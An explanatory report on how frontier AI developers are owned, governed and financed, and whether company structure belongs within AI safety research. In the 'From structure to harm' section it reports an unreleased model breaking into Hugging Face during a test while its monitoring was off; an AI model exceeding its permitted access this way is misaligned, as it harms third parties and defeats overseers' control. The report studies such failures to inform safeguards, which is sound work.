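# The organisation and financing of AI developers as subjects of safety research

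## How are AI developers organised, governed and financed?

An AI developer is an organisation of any legal form that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; the AI division of the rocket company SpaceX, formerly the separate company xAI; and several Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They sell broadly similar products but have much less in common as companies. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the others are ordinary businesses or parts of one.

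Discussions of these differences tend to conflate legal structure, internal organisation and financing. Legal structure determines who owns and controls a company. Internal organisation covers reporting lines and permissions, such as whom the safety staff report to and who may stop a release. Financing covers where the money comes from and on what conditions. Each can change without the other two changing. For example, a company can take on new investors without changing its charter, or break up its safety team without changing who owns its shares.

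### Ownership and control

An ordinary share in a corporation gives its owner a claim on the company's value and a vote. Shareholders seldom run the business themselves, but elect a board of directors, a small group that hires and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Control rights are the legal powers to appoint or remove directors, block a decision or change the company's charter, its founding legal document. These rights need not be proportional to ownership, so a party that owns little of a company can have strong control rights, and a large owner may have none.

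OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the company reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, even though Microsoft's stake is slightly larger. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed an earlier version of the plan, says the nonprofit has the sole right to appoint directors but only a non-exclusive right to remove them. This means someone else can also remove a director, but only the Foundation can name the successor.

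Company law requires directors to make decisions carefully and to be loyal to the company rather than to themselves. In an ordinary American corporation, loyalty mainly means serving the stockholders' financial interest, so a director who gives up profit for a public cause has to explain how this will eventually benefit the stockholders.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a duty that extends beyond its stockholders' returns. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that its directors may pursue those returns together with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set how much weight each aim should get, so a board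 could stay within its duty whether it released a model or held it back at great financial cost.

The status is also only as durable as the charter, since whoever can amend the charter can remove the public purpose from it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, reports that xAI registered in Nevada as a standard for-profit in March 2023, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of the form) in April 2023, and dropped the status in May 2024. A year later, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

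For that reason, some developers back their stated public purpose with control rights. A mission-protecting structure is any legal arrangement meant to stop owners or investors from overriding that purpose. The easiest to picture is a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to insiders. If it controls a for-profit company, the company can sell shares to raise money while the nonprofit still chooses the directors.

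Much depends on how separate the OpenAI Foundation's board is from the company's, and most of the Foundation's directors sit on both. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attend the company's board only as non-voting observers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the arrangement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries about the shared directors, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation itself also has a financial interest in the company's growth, because it owns shares and holds a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

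A purpose trust gives oversight of a company to trustees outside it. Trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's founding document directs. In a purpose trust, they must use it to serve an aim, rather than to benefit named people such as the founder's children, as in more familiar trusts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds stock that lets its trustees elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic states that the trustees own no equity in the company and take no share of its profits.

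The trust's power depends on a class of shares with special voting rights. A company may issue several classes of share and give each different rights to money and votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, lists ordinary shares with one vote each, shares with no vote, the trust's shares, which elect directors but earn nothing, and a single founders' share, which also earns nothing but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If all the other shares together carry 1,000 votes, the founders' share carries about 1,004, and if they carry 2,000, it carries about 2,008. The founders' share therefore keeps its majority when the company sells new voting stock to outsiders, while an ordinary majority holder's percentage would fall.

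### Who may stop a release

Boards meet occasionally, and managers and their staff make most decisions about a model. Developers describe part of how these decisions are made in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually explicit about who does what.

Staff first run automated tests on a new model and compile the results. A Safety Advisory Group uses them to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, for example in biology or hacking. If it has, staff prepare a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year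 terms and can decide without them. A board committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

So the people closest to the test results can only advise on a release. Under this text, the board can block it, but the chief executive's decision stands unless the board acts. An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general gave the safety committee stronger authority. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee may halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

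This procedure is changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI still applied the framework a few weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which classes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had divided the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The division matters because a company's staff and automated agents may use a model well before customers do, and a veto over public release would come too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

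At Anthropic the equivalent document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is revised often; three versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It is harder to establish who has the final say on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the prospectus as showing who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Both may be right, since someone could have the power to pause a release without having the final say on it.

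Reporting lines can also change without outsiders being able to tell. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Internal organisation is the hardest of the three matters to study from outside because changes to it, unlike changes to a charter, usually leave no public record.

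### Where the money comes from

Developers spend heavily on computing before a model earns anything, and they can cover the gap with equity, debt or instruments that start as one and become the other. Equity is money that investors pay for shares. The company never has to return it, and the investors gain or lose with the share price. Debt requires fixed payments on fixed dates, however the models turn out. Lenders normally have no vote, but they can go to court if the company misses a payment. Instruments that begin as debt and end as equity can make accounts hard to read. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, for example, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes an $80 billion "loss" at Anthropic, in a half-year when its cash flow was positive, to notes that the company had to revalue as its stock rose.

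A strategic investor is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the developer. Microsoft, which sells computing capacity to OpenAI and markets its own AI products, had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and the 2025 reorganisation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation*. Such an investor can have influence beyond its voting rights. Strategic partners hold most of Anthropic's non-voting shares, and a developer may still depend on the data centres of a partner without a vote.

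Long-term computing commitments are contracts to buy capacity for years ahead. Like loans, they oblige the developer to pay regardless of customer demand. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The gap is no sign of insolvency, because the payments fall due over years, but most of the money has to come from future sales or future investors.

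In an initial public offering, a company lists its shares on an exchange and sells them to the public. It first files a prospectus with the regulator (in the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission) describing its business, its risks and the rights of each share class. The company receives the money from newly issued shares, while early holders receive the money from any shares they sell. Anthropic's offering provided for both kinds of sale. Once listed, the company must publish regular results, and investors' trades set its market value every trading day. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially in June without setting a date, and said that some of its plans "are likely easier as a private company", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

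### The main developers compared

The table shows the position in December 2026, or at an earlier date where the latest information is older. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on the companies' documents and Stokel-Walker's comparison. The legal forms of the other four come from the Future of Life Institute's survey, which dates from after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025.

| Developer | Legal form | Who appoints the board | Main sources of money | Who takes the final release decision |
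|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation, all directors | Equity, including Microsoft's stake of about 27% (October 2025) | Chief executive or designate; the board may reverse (April 2025 framework, under revision) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, publicly traded | The trust, four of seven; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of those votes in the founders' hands | Equity, including strategic partners; public share sale | Not clear from the prospectus |
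| Google DeepMind | For-profit, part of Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | For-profit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SpaceX's AI division | Part of SpaceX; as xAI it gave up benefit status in 2024 | Unknown | SpaceX was marketing a public share sale in June 2026; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | For-profit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" marks a gap in the table and does not imply secrecy. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed companies, and their filings describe how shareholders elect directors. Coverage of this subject is typically uneven. The Future of Life Institute devotes several paragraphs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements but only a single line each to Google DeepMind's and Meta's. Observers write about the unusual companies and give little scrutiny to the conventional ones, which are needed for comparison.

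### From structure to harm

Any effect of a developer's structure and financing on safety would be indirect. They would influence the decisions people at the developer make, which affect the safeguards a model gets and therefore the chance of harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for the later steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developer puts in place and how it tests them. The claim that structure and financing influence the developer's decisions is separate and harder to show.

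An episode at OpenAI illustrates the difference. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained by saying that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. The sequence from decision to missing safeguard to harm is clear, but the reason for the decision is less so. Pachocki described a misjudgement rather than an attempt to save money, and a developer with any owner and any source of funds could have made the same one. The extra computing is large enough to matter to a company that is short of computing or behind schedule, so money could influence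 the next decision of this kind. To show that it did, a researcher would need to know who decided whether to use the extra computing, and what they stood to lose by using it.

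## Is the developer itself a proper subject for safety research?

To find out why OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, a researcher would have to interview managers and read budgets rather than examine a model. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this work belongs to their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's work and which of them governments treat as experts. A government safety institute may therefore never consult a scholar of company boards who is considered outside the field, even if that scholar knows something the institute needs.

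The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a project as part of AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of a developer's reporting lines would qualify if it aimed to reduce such harms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, as a property of an AI system that avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. This definition mentions institutions only as possible victims. Under it, safety research studies the AI system, even though the developer may be the reason the system is safe or unsafe.

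### The case for including the developer

Engineers who work on aircraft and reactors have long treated the machine as only one part of the system they study. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI. They define an AI system as the data, software and tests together with the people who set its requirements, the procedures for approving it, and the incentives of everyone involved. They define it this broadly because an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

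One example is a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill a patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers were explicitly worried about bias. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the mistake, because the developers made it when they chose to predict costs.

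The example supports studying the human decisions behind a model as well as the model itself, because one such decision made a working model harmful. But it gives no reason to think that the owners or the source of funds influenced that decision, and a charity could have picked the same measure.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, includes more of the company in the subject, drawing on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson's view of the subject covers the interests and attitudes of management and the effect of the law on accident investigations. Dobbe was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts published in early 2025. The report's definition of system safety included organisational structures, but Dobbe found no trace of the idea in its executive summary or recommendations. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National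 Security* (2025) similarly argues that the meanings of "safety" current in AI seldom overlap with the meaning in safety-critical industries. If so, limiting safety to technical matters departs from established usage.

Some of these allies would narrow the field in another way. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, which brought many safety researchers into the field. Their argument about organisations doesn't depend on this rejection, and it applies equally to a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon and one whose model misjudges patients.

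A different argument for inclusion starts from existing safeguards. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its operators intend, whether that is generating power or destroying cities. The remaining danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. Casper also thinks an AI catastrophe would be very unlikely to begin with people who were following the best safety practice of their day.

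A commenter on the essay accepted most of this but drew a different conclusion. The commenter argued that some laboratories study dangerous viruses at too low a level of containment, but that this doesn't mean the inventors of high containment wasted their time. Somebody has to invent the precaution, and somebody else has to get laboratories to use it. Casper replied that alignment methods should exist, but that leading companies and their allies give them more attention than their usefulness justifies.

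Some invented numbers show why both of them are partly right. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of misuse on the models that use it, and a developer runs it on half its models, all of which attract equal amounts of misuse. The safeguard then stops 45% of all misuse. Improving it to stop 99% raises the total to 49.5%, while running the original version on 80% of models raises it to 72%. But if the safeguard stops only 10% of misuse, running it on every model stops only 10% of the total, and technical work to improve it is plainly more useful. Which kind of research is more useful therefore depends on whether the main weakness is the safeguard itself or how widely the developer uses it, and researchers can't find that out by studying models alone.

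Another commenter thought institutional problems would become obsolete within a few decades, because systems much smarter than people would solve them. Casper doubts that ordinary institutions will lose control in that way. The objection has less force against studying today's developers, because the same commenter expects the next few decades to be decisive, and the organisations that build the systems will be making decisions throughout them.

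People can also change a company's structure on purpose, as OpenAI's reorganisation and xAI's abandoned benefit status show. Kroll and colleagues suggest senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes a much larger change, in which a company's workers would elect a second chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose top management together, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions. Large German companies already give workers half the seats on a supervisory board, but the shareholders pick the chair, who has the deciding vote.

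Ferreras complained that the first International AI Safety Report had not mentioned corporate design as an obstacle to safe AI. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), partly addresses this complaint. It lists culture, leadership structure and incentives among the factors that affect risk management, and trusts and oversight committees among the possible remedies. The passage explains little about how culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management, beyond stating that they do so "in various ways".

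Research on a developer's structure may be useful because the structure can change, but changing it would not necessarily reduce risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) has a category for board structure and another for protections against conflicts of interest, meant to let leaders put safety before profit when it matters. Their inclusion shows that someone proposed these remedies, not that they work. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars and would not have to pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone, so all of them have an incentive to hurry and to spend too little on safety. If this pressure is equally strong at every company, comparing their charters may reveal nothing, and the remedy would have to come from outside the companies. Researchers would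 still have to study developers to find out whether the pressure is equally strong.

### The case for a narrow field

Prominent defenders of a narrow safety field were mostly not arguing about company structure, so anyone arguing against studying it has to draw on their other disputes. One of these is about the field's name, but past usage is a weak guide to what the name covers because usage has changed so quickly. According to *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, "AI safety" was until recently the most common term for technical work on existential risk from AI. Yet a researcher told the essay's author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", where five years earlier the researcher might have swapped the two words.

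Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, collected more substantial objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for well over a decade, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because the two problems call for different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute preferred to name each concern precisely. Albergotti compared this with the American workplace safety agency, which would do its job worse if it also had to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. Others in the industry feared that "safety" would become a partisan word and lose support. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered that early work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition, and that others were now trying to narrow it.

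All of them were discussing issues such as bias and content moderation, so Yudkowsky's point about different problems doesn't fully apply to research on developers. Someone who studies whether a board can stop a dangerous release is working on the same danger as someone who tests the model. The worry about partisanship applies better. Ferreras argues for workers' power on safety grounds and, in the same essay, for taking power back from "Broligarchs". These politics give opponents a motive to dismiss the safety claim and supporters a motive to accept it too quickly.

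*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that AI safety is political, since its supporters ask governments to regulate computing power and impose liability. The essay objects only when they campaign on unrelated matters such as housing. By that standard, company ownership is a fair topic only if it affects the danger from AI, but the standard doesn't provide a way to determine in advance whether it does.

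A more serious worry is that a broad field will lose its standards. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against classifying research by its effects. Training models on human ratings, for example, makes them both more obedient and more capable, so it helps safety but also speeds up the technology. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Ngo would define alignment research by its content, as work on models' worst-case behaviour and on what goes on inside them. Ngo's chart of the field has no place for companies, but it covers only alignment research, not everything that could make AI safer. The title of a later essay, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), suggests that Ngo does not want to exclude the study of power.

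Ngo's history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), describes what loose standards can lead to. Researchers at OpenAI justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the race to build stronger AI. Others defended rapid progress by arguing that it would use up the easy gains, making later progress slower and safer. Ngo considers one version of that argument unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always imagine that holding back would have turned out worse.

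Research on companies could go wrong in the same way. An executive can call a new share class a safety measure as easily as a researcher can call a browsing tool one. A definition based on purpose, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, is particularly vulnerable to this because anyone can claim to have a purpose.

Yet Ngo's history is also an argument for studying developers. Ngo thinks the field declined because people came to favour arguments that led towards money, prestige and power, especially inside AI companies. If this is right, developers' incentives have shaped even what counts as safety research. This is one participant's account, and it includes no comparison with a company whose incentives were different, but the claim is important enough to check. A reply, *Pragmatisation the way forward*, argues that the field's mistake was to treat safety as a purely scientific problem. It proposes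 splitting the field into an intellectual arm, which can maintain strict norms, and political and financial arms, which work with power as it exists.

Claims about a developer's culture are also hard to disprove, because a phrase such as "safety culture" can cover almost any behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tries to score it, and gives one company 25% for "tone from the top" and 10% for risk culture, based on passages from its published policy. The only sign of risk culture the assessment found there was a plan to update the company's measures over time. These scores depend on how the policy is written, so a careless company could outscore a careful one by publishing a fuller, better-written policy.

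The problem gets worse if companies respond to the score. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), which treats the organisation as a foundation for governing AI, warns that organisational governance can decay into formalistic compliance, where a company would have more committees without being more cautious. This is a good reason to distrust studies that count committees, but a weaker reason to avoid the subject, because researchers can also look at what happened after a committee objected.

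Finally, law, economics and management studies took up this subject before safety research did. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, sets out a research agenda for economists that includes subsidies and restrictions to steer AI development, oversight, competition rules and the sharing of information. An economist is better equipped than most machine-learning researchers to work out how an investor's contract affects a company's decisions, but usually lacks a way to measure the result. Judging whether a developer released a model too early requires understanding what the tests found and what the missing safeguard would have done. The older disciplines have the methods and safety researchers understand the outcome, so they have reason to work together rather than leave the subject to each other.

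### How the subject entered research agendas

AI governance became a research programme before the governance of AI companies did. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, discussed corporations in connection with incentives for safety, competition and government regulation. Slides by Dafoe that the Future of Life Institute published in 2019 divide the field into the technical landscape, politics and "ideal governance", and place institutional design under the last of these. A text from the Future of Humanity Institute, the centre's parent at Oxford, deals more directly with a company's internal organisation. It discusses how a developer of superintelligence should set up control over the system and share the proceeds, a problem it calls "constitution design". These texts treat the developer mainly as a competitor in a race or the future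 holder of enormous power. They do not yet treat the effect of its board and investors on upcoming releases as a separate topic.

Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum treated the developer as a subject for safety research in their 2021 paper, *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*. They surveyed what nine groups could do to improve how companies govern AI: managers, workers, investors, business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments. They did not try to rank the options.

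Two of the three also looked at how much attention the subject was getting. They searched an online forum popular with people concerned about AI's long-term effects and found six posts on AI and corporate governance, three of which were about their own work, compared with 45 on AI and public policy. In the academic literature they found a good deal on liability law and some publications by management consultants, but no foundational research on the main questions. They admitted that a keyword search misses some relevant work. Still, the results count against the idea that other disciplines were already covering the subject adequately, at least in 2021.

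The following year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Ideal governance*, a blog post about how to design a system for governing a company or a country from scratch. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a standard account of what safety research is supposed to prevent. It lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races, AI systems that escape control, and organisational risks, which include those arising within the developer itself.

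Matthew Wearden's 2024 corporate governance agenda lists nearly sixty questions under five headings: risk assessment, incident reporting, committee design, risk awareness, and the duties of senior managers and boards. Wearden asks, for instance, what technical expertise committee members need, how much confidential information they must see before they can challenge a decision, and how to measure risk awareness accurately. Other questions concern how pay could make committees more independent, and whether a regime like Britain's, which holds senior bankers personally accountable for their area of the business, would work for AI.

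Most of the questions are about how a company should do something, and only a handful are about what effect an arrangement has. The question closest to ownership is whether a committee works better in a for-profit, a limited-profit or a nonprofit organisation. It does not cover whether a better committee makes a safer model. No question concerns investors or lenders. One of the first readers to comment asked for estimates of effect sizes, meaning how much difference any of this makes, which the list does leave out.

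### What the Singapore Consensus includes

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities grew out of a meeting that May of more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It covers only technical research and explicitly excludes AI policy research, so one would expect it not to cover the companies themselves.

Section 1.2, on "system safety assessment", includes "processes and incentives in an organisation" in the study of system safety. It gives the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its own system. The company might escalate the matter quickly and work to reduce the risk, or it might play the same discovery down to concentrate on other priorities. According to the section, the risk therefore depends "in large part" on the company's processes for identifying and responding to such problems.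 The section also notes that audits of organisational safety are not common in AI.

The chapter on building systems states the case even more plainly, using the argument from unused safeguards in a document about technical research. It says that established methods such as monitoring and adversarial testing could probably have prevented some recent incidents. It therefore makes it a research priority to understand the "internal organizational processes that lead to absent or insufficient application of safeguards".

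The two halves are consistent if "policy" means what governments should do. The boundary then lies between the developer and the state, and the developer's procedures are part of the system that engineers assess, as they would be in aviation. Read this way, the consensus is a precedent for studying how safety staff report and who can delay a release.

Section 1.2 is a weaker precedent for studying who owns the company, because it does not mention shareholders, directors or investors. The word "incentives" could cover them, but the section does not use it that way. It also blames most safety failures partly on poor risk management without giving a count of failures. The passage is not wholly independent of the debate, since Casper was one of the document's three lead writers. It did survive participants' comments on several drafts, which shows that a broad group found the idea acceptable,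 but not that they were enthusiastic about it.

### Three tests for a research question

Sorting the questions one might ask about the developer is more useful than arguing over whether "the developer" belongs to safety research. A question could reasonably qualify if it states a causal claim about risk, if some observation would count against that claim, and if an answer would change a decision. The first condition excludes work connected to safety only by its author's good intentions. The second addresses Ngo's complaint about arguments that no event could refute. The third excludes true findings that no one can use.

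Researchers could ask whether a safety team that reports to the board delays more releases than one that reports to the chief executive. The causal claim is that a team with access to people above the chief executive can hold back a model that the chief executive wants to ship. This is a claim about risk only if the extra delays fall on models with unresolved dangers, so a careful researcher would count those delays separately from delays caused by slow paperwork. It would be evidence against the claim if both kinds of team delayed equally often when faced with similar test results, or if a company changed the reporting line and its delays stayed the same. The answer would help boards decide whom their safety teams should report to, and help regulators decide whether to require a reporting line to the board. The question therefore qualifies as safety research, although it would be hard to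 design a study that collects the evidence from a few secretive companies.

"Should a profit-making company be building technology this powerful?" is an important question whose answer could change a decision, but it belongs to political philosophy, which has its own standards for judging it. The question makes no causal claim, and no observation would settle it. If profit-making developers went ten years without an accident, someone who objects to private power over everyone's future could consistently go on objecting. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm, and for this reason they leave much of that work outside AI safety.

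Part of the question can be tested, such as whether profit-making developers test dangerous models for less time than developers under nonprofit control. The answer could disappoint either side, which is a good sign that the question is a fair one. Researchers could also study whether the workers' veto Ferreras proposes would stop more unsafe releases, but the assertion that ethical AI requires such a veto is so far a political position.

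Plain description, such as a table of who appoints whose directors, fails the tests because it makes no causal claim, but researchers can't compare developers without it. It is therefore sensible to admit description when a question that passes the tests depends on it. Catastrophes are also too rare to count, so researchers will often have to observe something earlier in the chain, such as a skipped safety test or an overruled objection, and then argue that it matters. Technical researchers do the same when they test a model in a simulated emergency. The tests are not specific to companies, and some research on models would have difficulty passing them.

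It is easy to make vague claims about money, so the tests are useful there too. "Investors corrupt safety" is too vague to be proved false. A more specific claim, that a developer running short of cash spends less time testing before a release, could turn out to be false, and a board that knew whether it was true might raise its next round of funding earlier.

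## How could financing change the risks a developer takes?

Money might influence a release even when a developer isn't short of cash. Owners, lenders, suppliers and staff all gain or lose by what a developer does, and managers can feel pressure from any of them without being given an order. Economic theory describes most of these incentives fairly precisely, but it can't show that anybody acted on them. The sums that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 help to show how strong some of these incentives could be.

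### Harm that falls on outsiders

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer nearly all the damage. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that led to it. A developer that considers only its own finances will buy a safeguard if it saves the developer more than it costs, and will ignore what the safeguard would save the hospital.

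Liability law can give a developer a reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why this fails when the harm is very large. A court can't collect more than the injurer owns, so an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm it might do is "judgment-proof" against the rest of the claim and has too little reason to prevent the harm. Limited liability stops the court from collecting the rest from the company's shareholders, who can lose their shares but don't owe the company's debts.

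Suppose an AI accident would do $20 trillion of harm, and a precaution would cut its probability from 1% to 0.9%. The precaution is worth 0.001 × $20 trillion, or $20 billion, to society. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the value in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), can lose no more than that amount, so the precaution is worth at most 0.001 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, to them. If it costs $5 billion, society would want the company to buy it, but the owners would not.

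A higher valuation gives owners more to lose. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment in a company valued at $730 billion before the investment, or $840 billion after it. At that value, the same precaution would be worth at most $840 million to the owners. But even the owners of the $1.5 trillion company would bear only 7.5% of the harm, and less if the company survived the accident.

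The calculation assumes that owners care only about this company's value. A pension fund that owns shares across the economy would lose far more in a $20 trillion accident, as would anyone who lived through it. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also count the full $20 billion. A nonprofit owner might want to count it too but, like a bank, couldn't pay the damages.

Shavell also showed that the liability rule matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and the calculation above applies. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. If a court would consider the $5 billion precaution reasonable, spending that money saves the company an expected liability of $15 billion (1% of $1.5 trillion). This depends on judges being able to decide which precautions were reasonable for a technology that keeps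 changing, and on courts still functioning after the accident. Compulsory insurance and safety rules that apply before any accident avoid the second problem, though an insurer can also run out of money.

### Bills that fall due whatever happens

Anthropic's November amendment to its prospectus put its long-term commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. The October version had left the total blank. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes these commitments as running over the next two decades. Anthropic's income is much less certain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.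 The prospectus says that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

A fixed bill does not by itself make a developer hurry, because the developer owes the same amount whether it releases a model this month or next. Delay costs it only the lost sales. The bill starts to matter when the developer is short of cash. Suppose two developers each owe $6 billion this month and expect $6 billion of sales from a model that their safety staff want to hold back for a month. One has $100 billion in the bank and the other has $2 billion. If they wait, both lose some sales, but the poorer developer also misses its payment, and may lose its computing and then go out of business. It therefore has a much stronger reason to overrule its safety staff, even if the two models' test results are identical.

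The judgment-proof problem also gets worse as a company approaches failure. If its shares are worth only $50 billion, the precaution against the $20 trillion accident is worth at most $50 million to its owners. The owners also have a reason to do what economists call gambling for resurrection. A risky release might restore the value of their shares, and if it goes wrong they lose only shares that were already worth little.

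Anthropic is far from that position. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the sale. Together these sums would cover roughly three and a half years of computing bills at that rate without any revenue, although Anthropic also has other expenses. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, which is slightly less than the coming year's computing bills, but revenue had grown by 47% since the previous quarter.

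About $825 billion of these bills falls due after the next year, so any pressure from them should be weak until then and stronger later. Managers may feel that pressure well before the cash runs out if they think slower growth would deter the investors they will need. How strongly finance affects accidents has to be measured, which is easier in older hazardous industries.

Pausing work on the next model also differs from holding back a finished one. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A pause in training would leave the current products earning money, at least until rivals overtook them, but Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the idle computing capacity.

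A developer can buy computing that is easier to give up, but it costs more. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. It said the short-notice computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A manager who wants good quarterly results therefore has a reason to sign long contracts, which make it more expensive to slow down later. Anthropic has also sought long commitments from its customers, offering discounts for multi-year deals with minimum payments.

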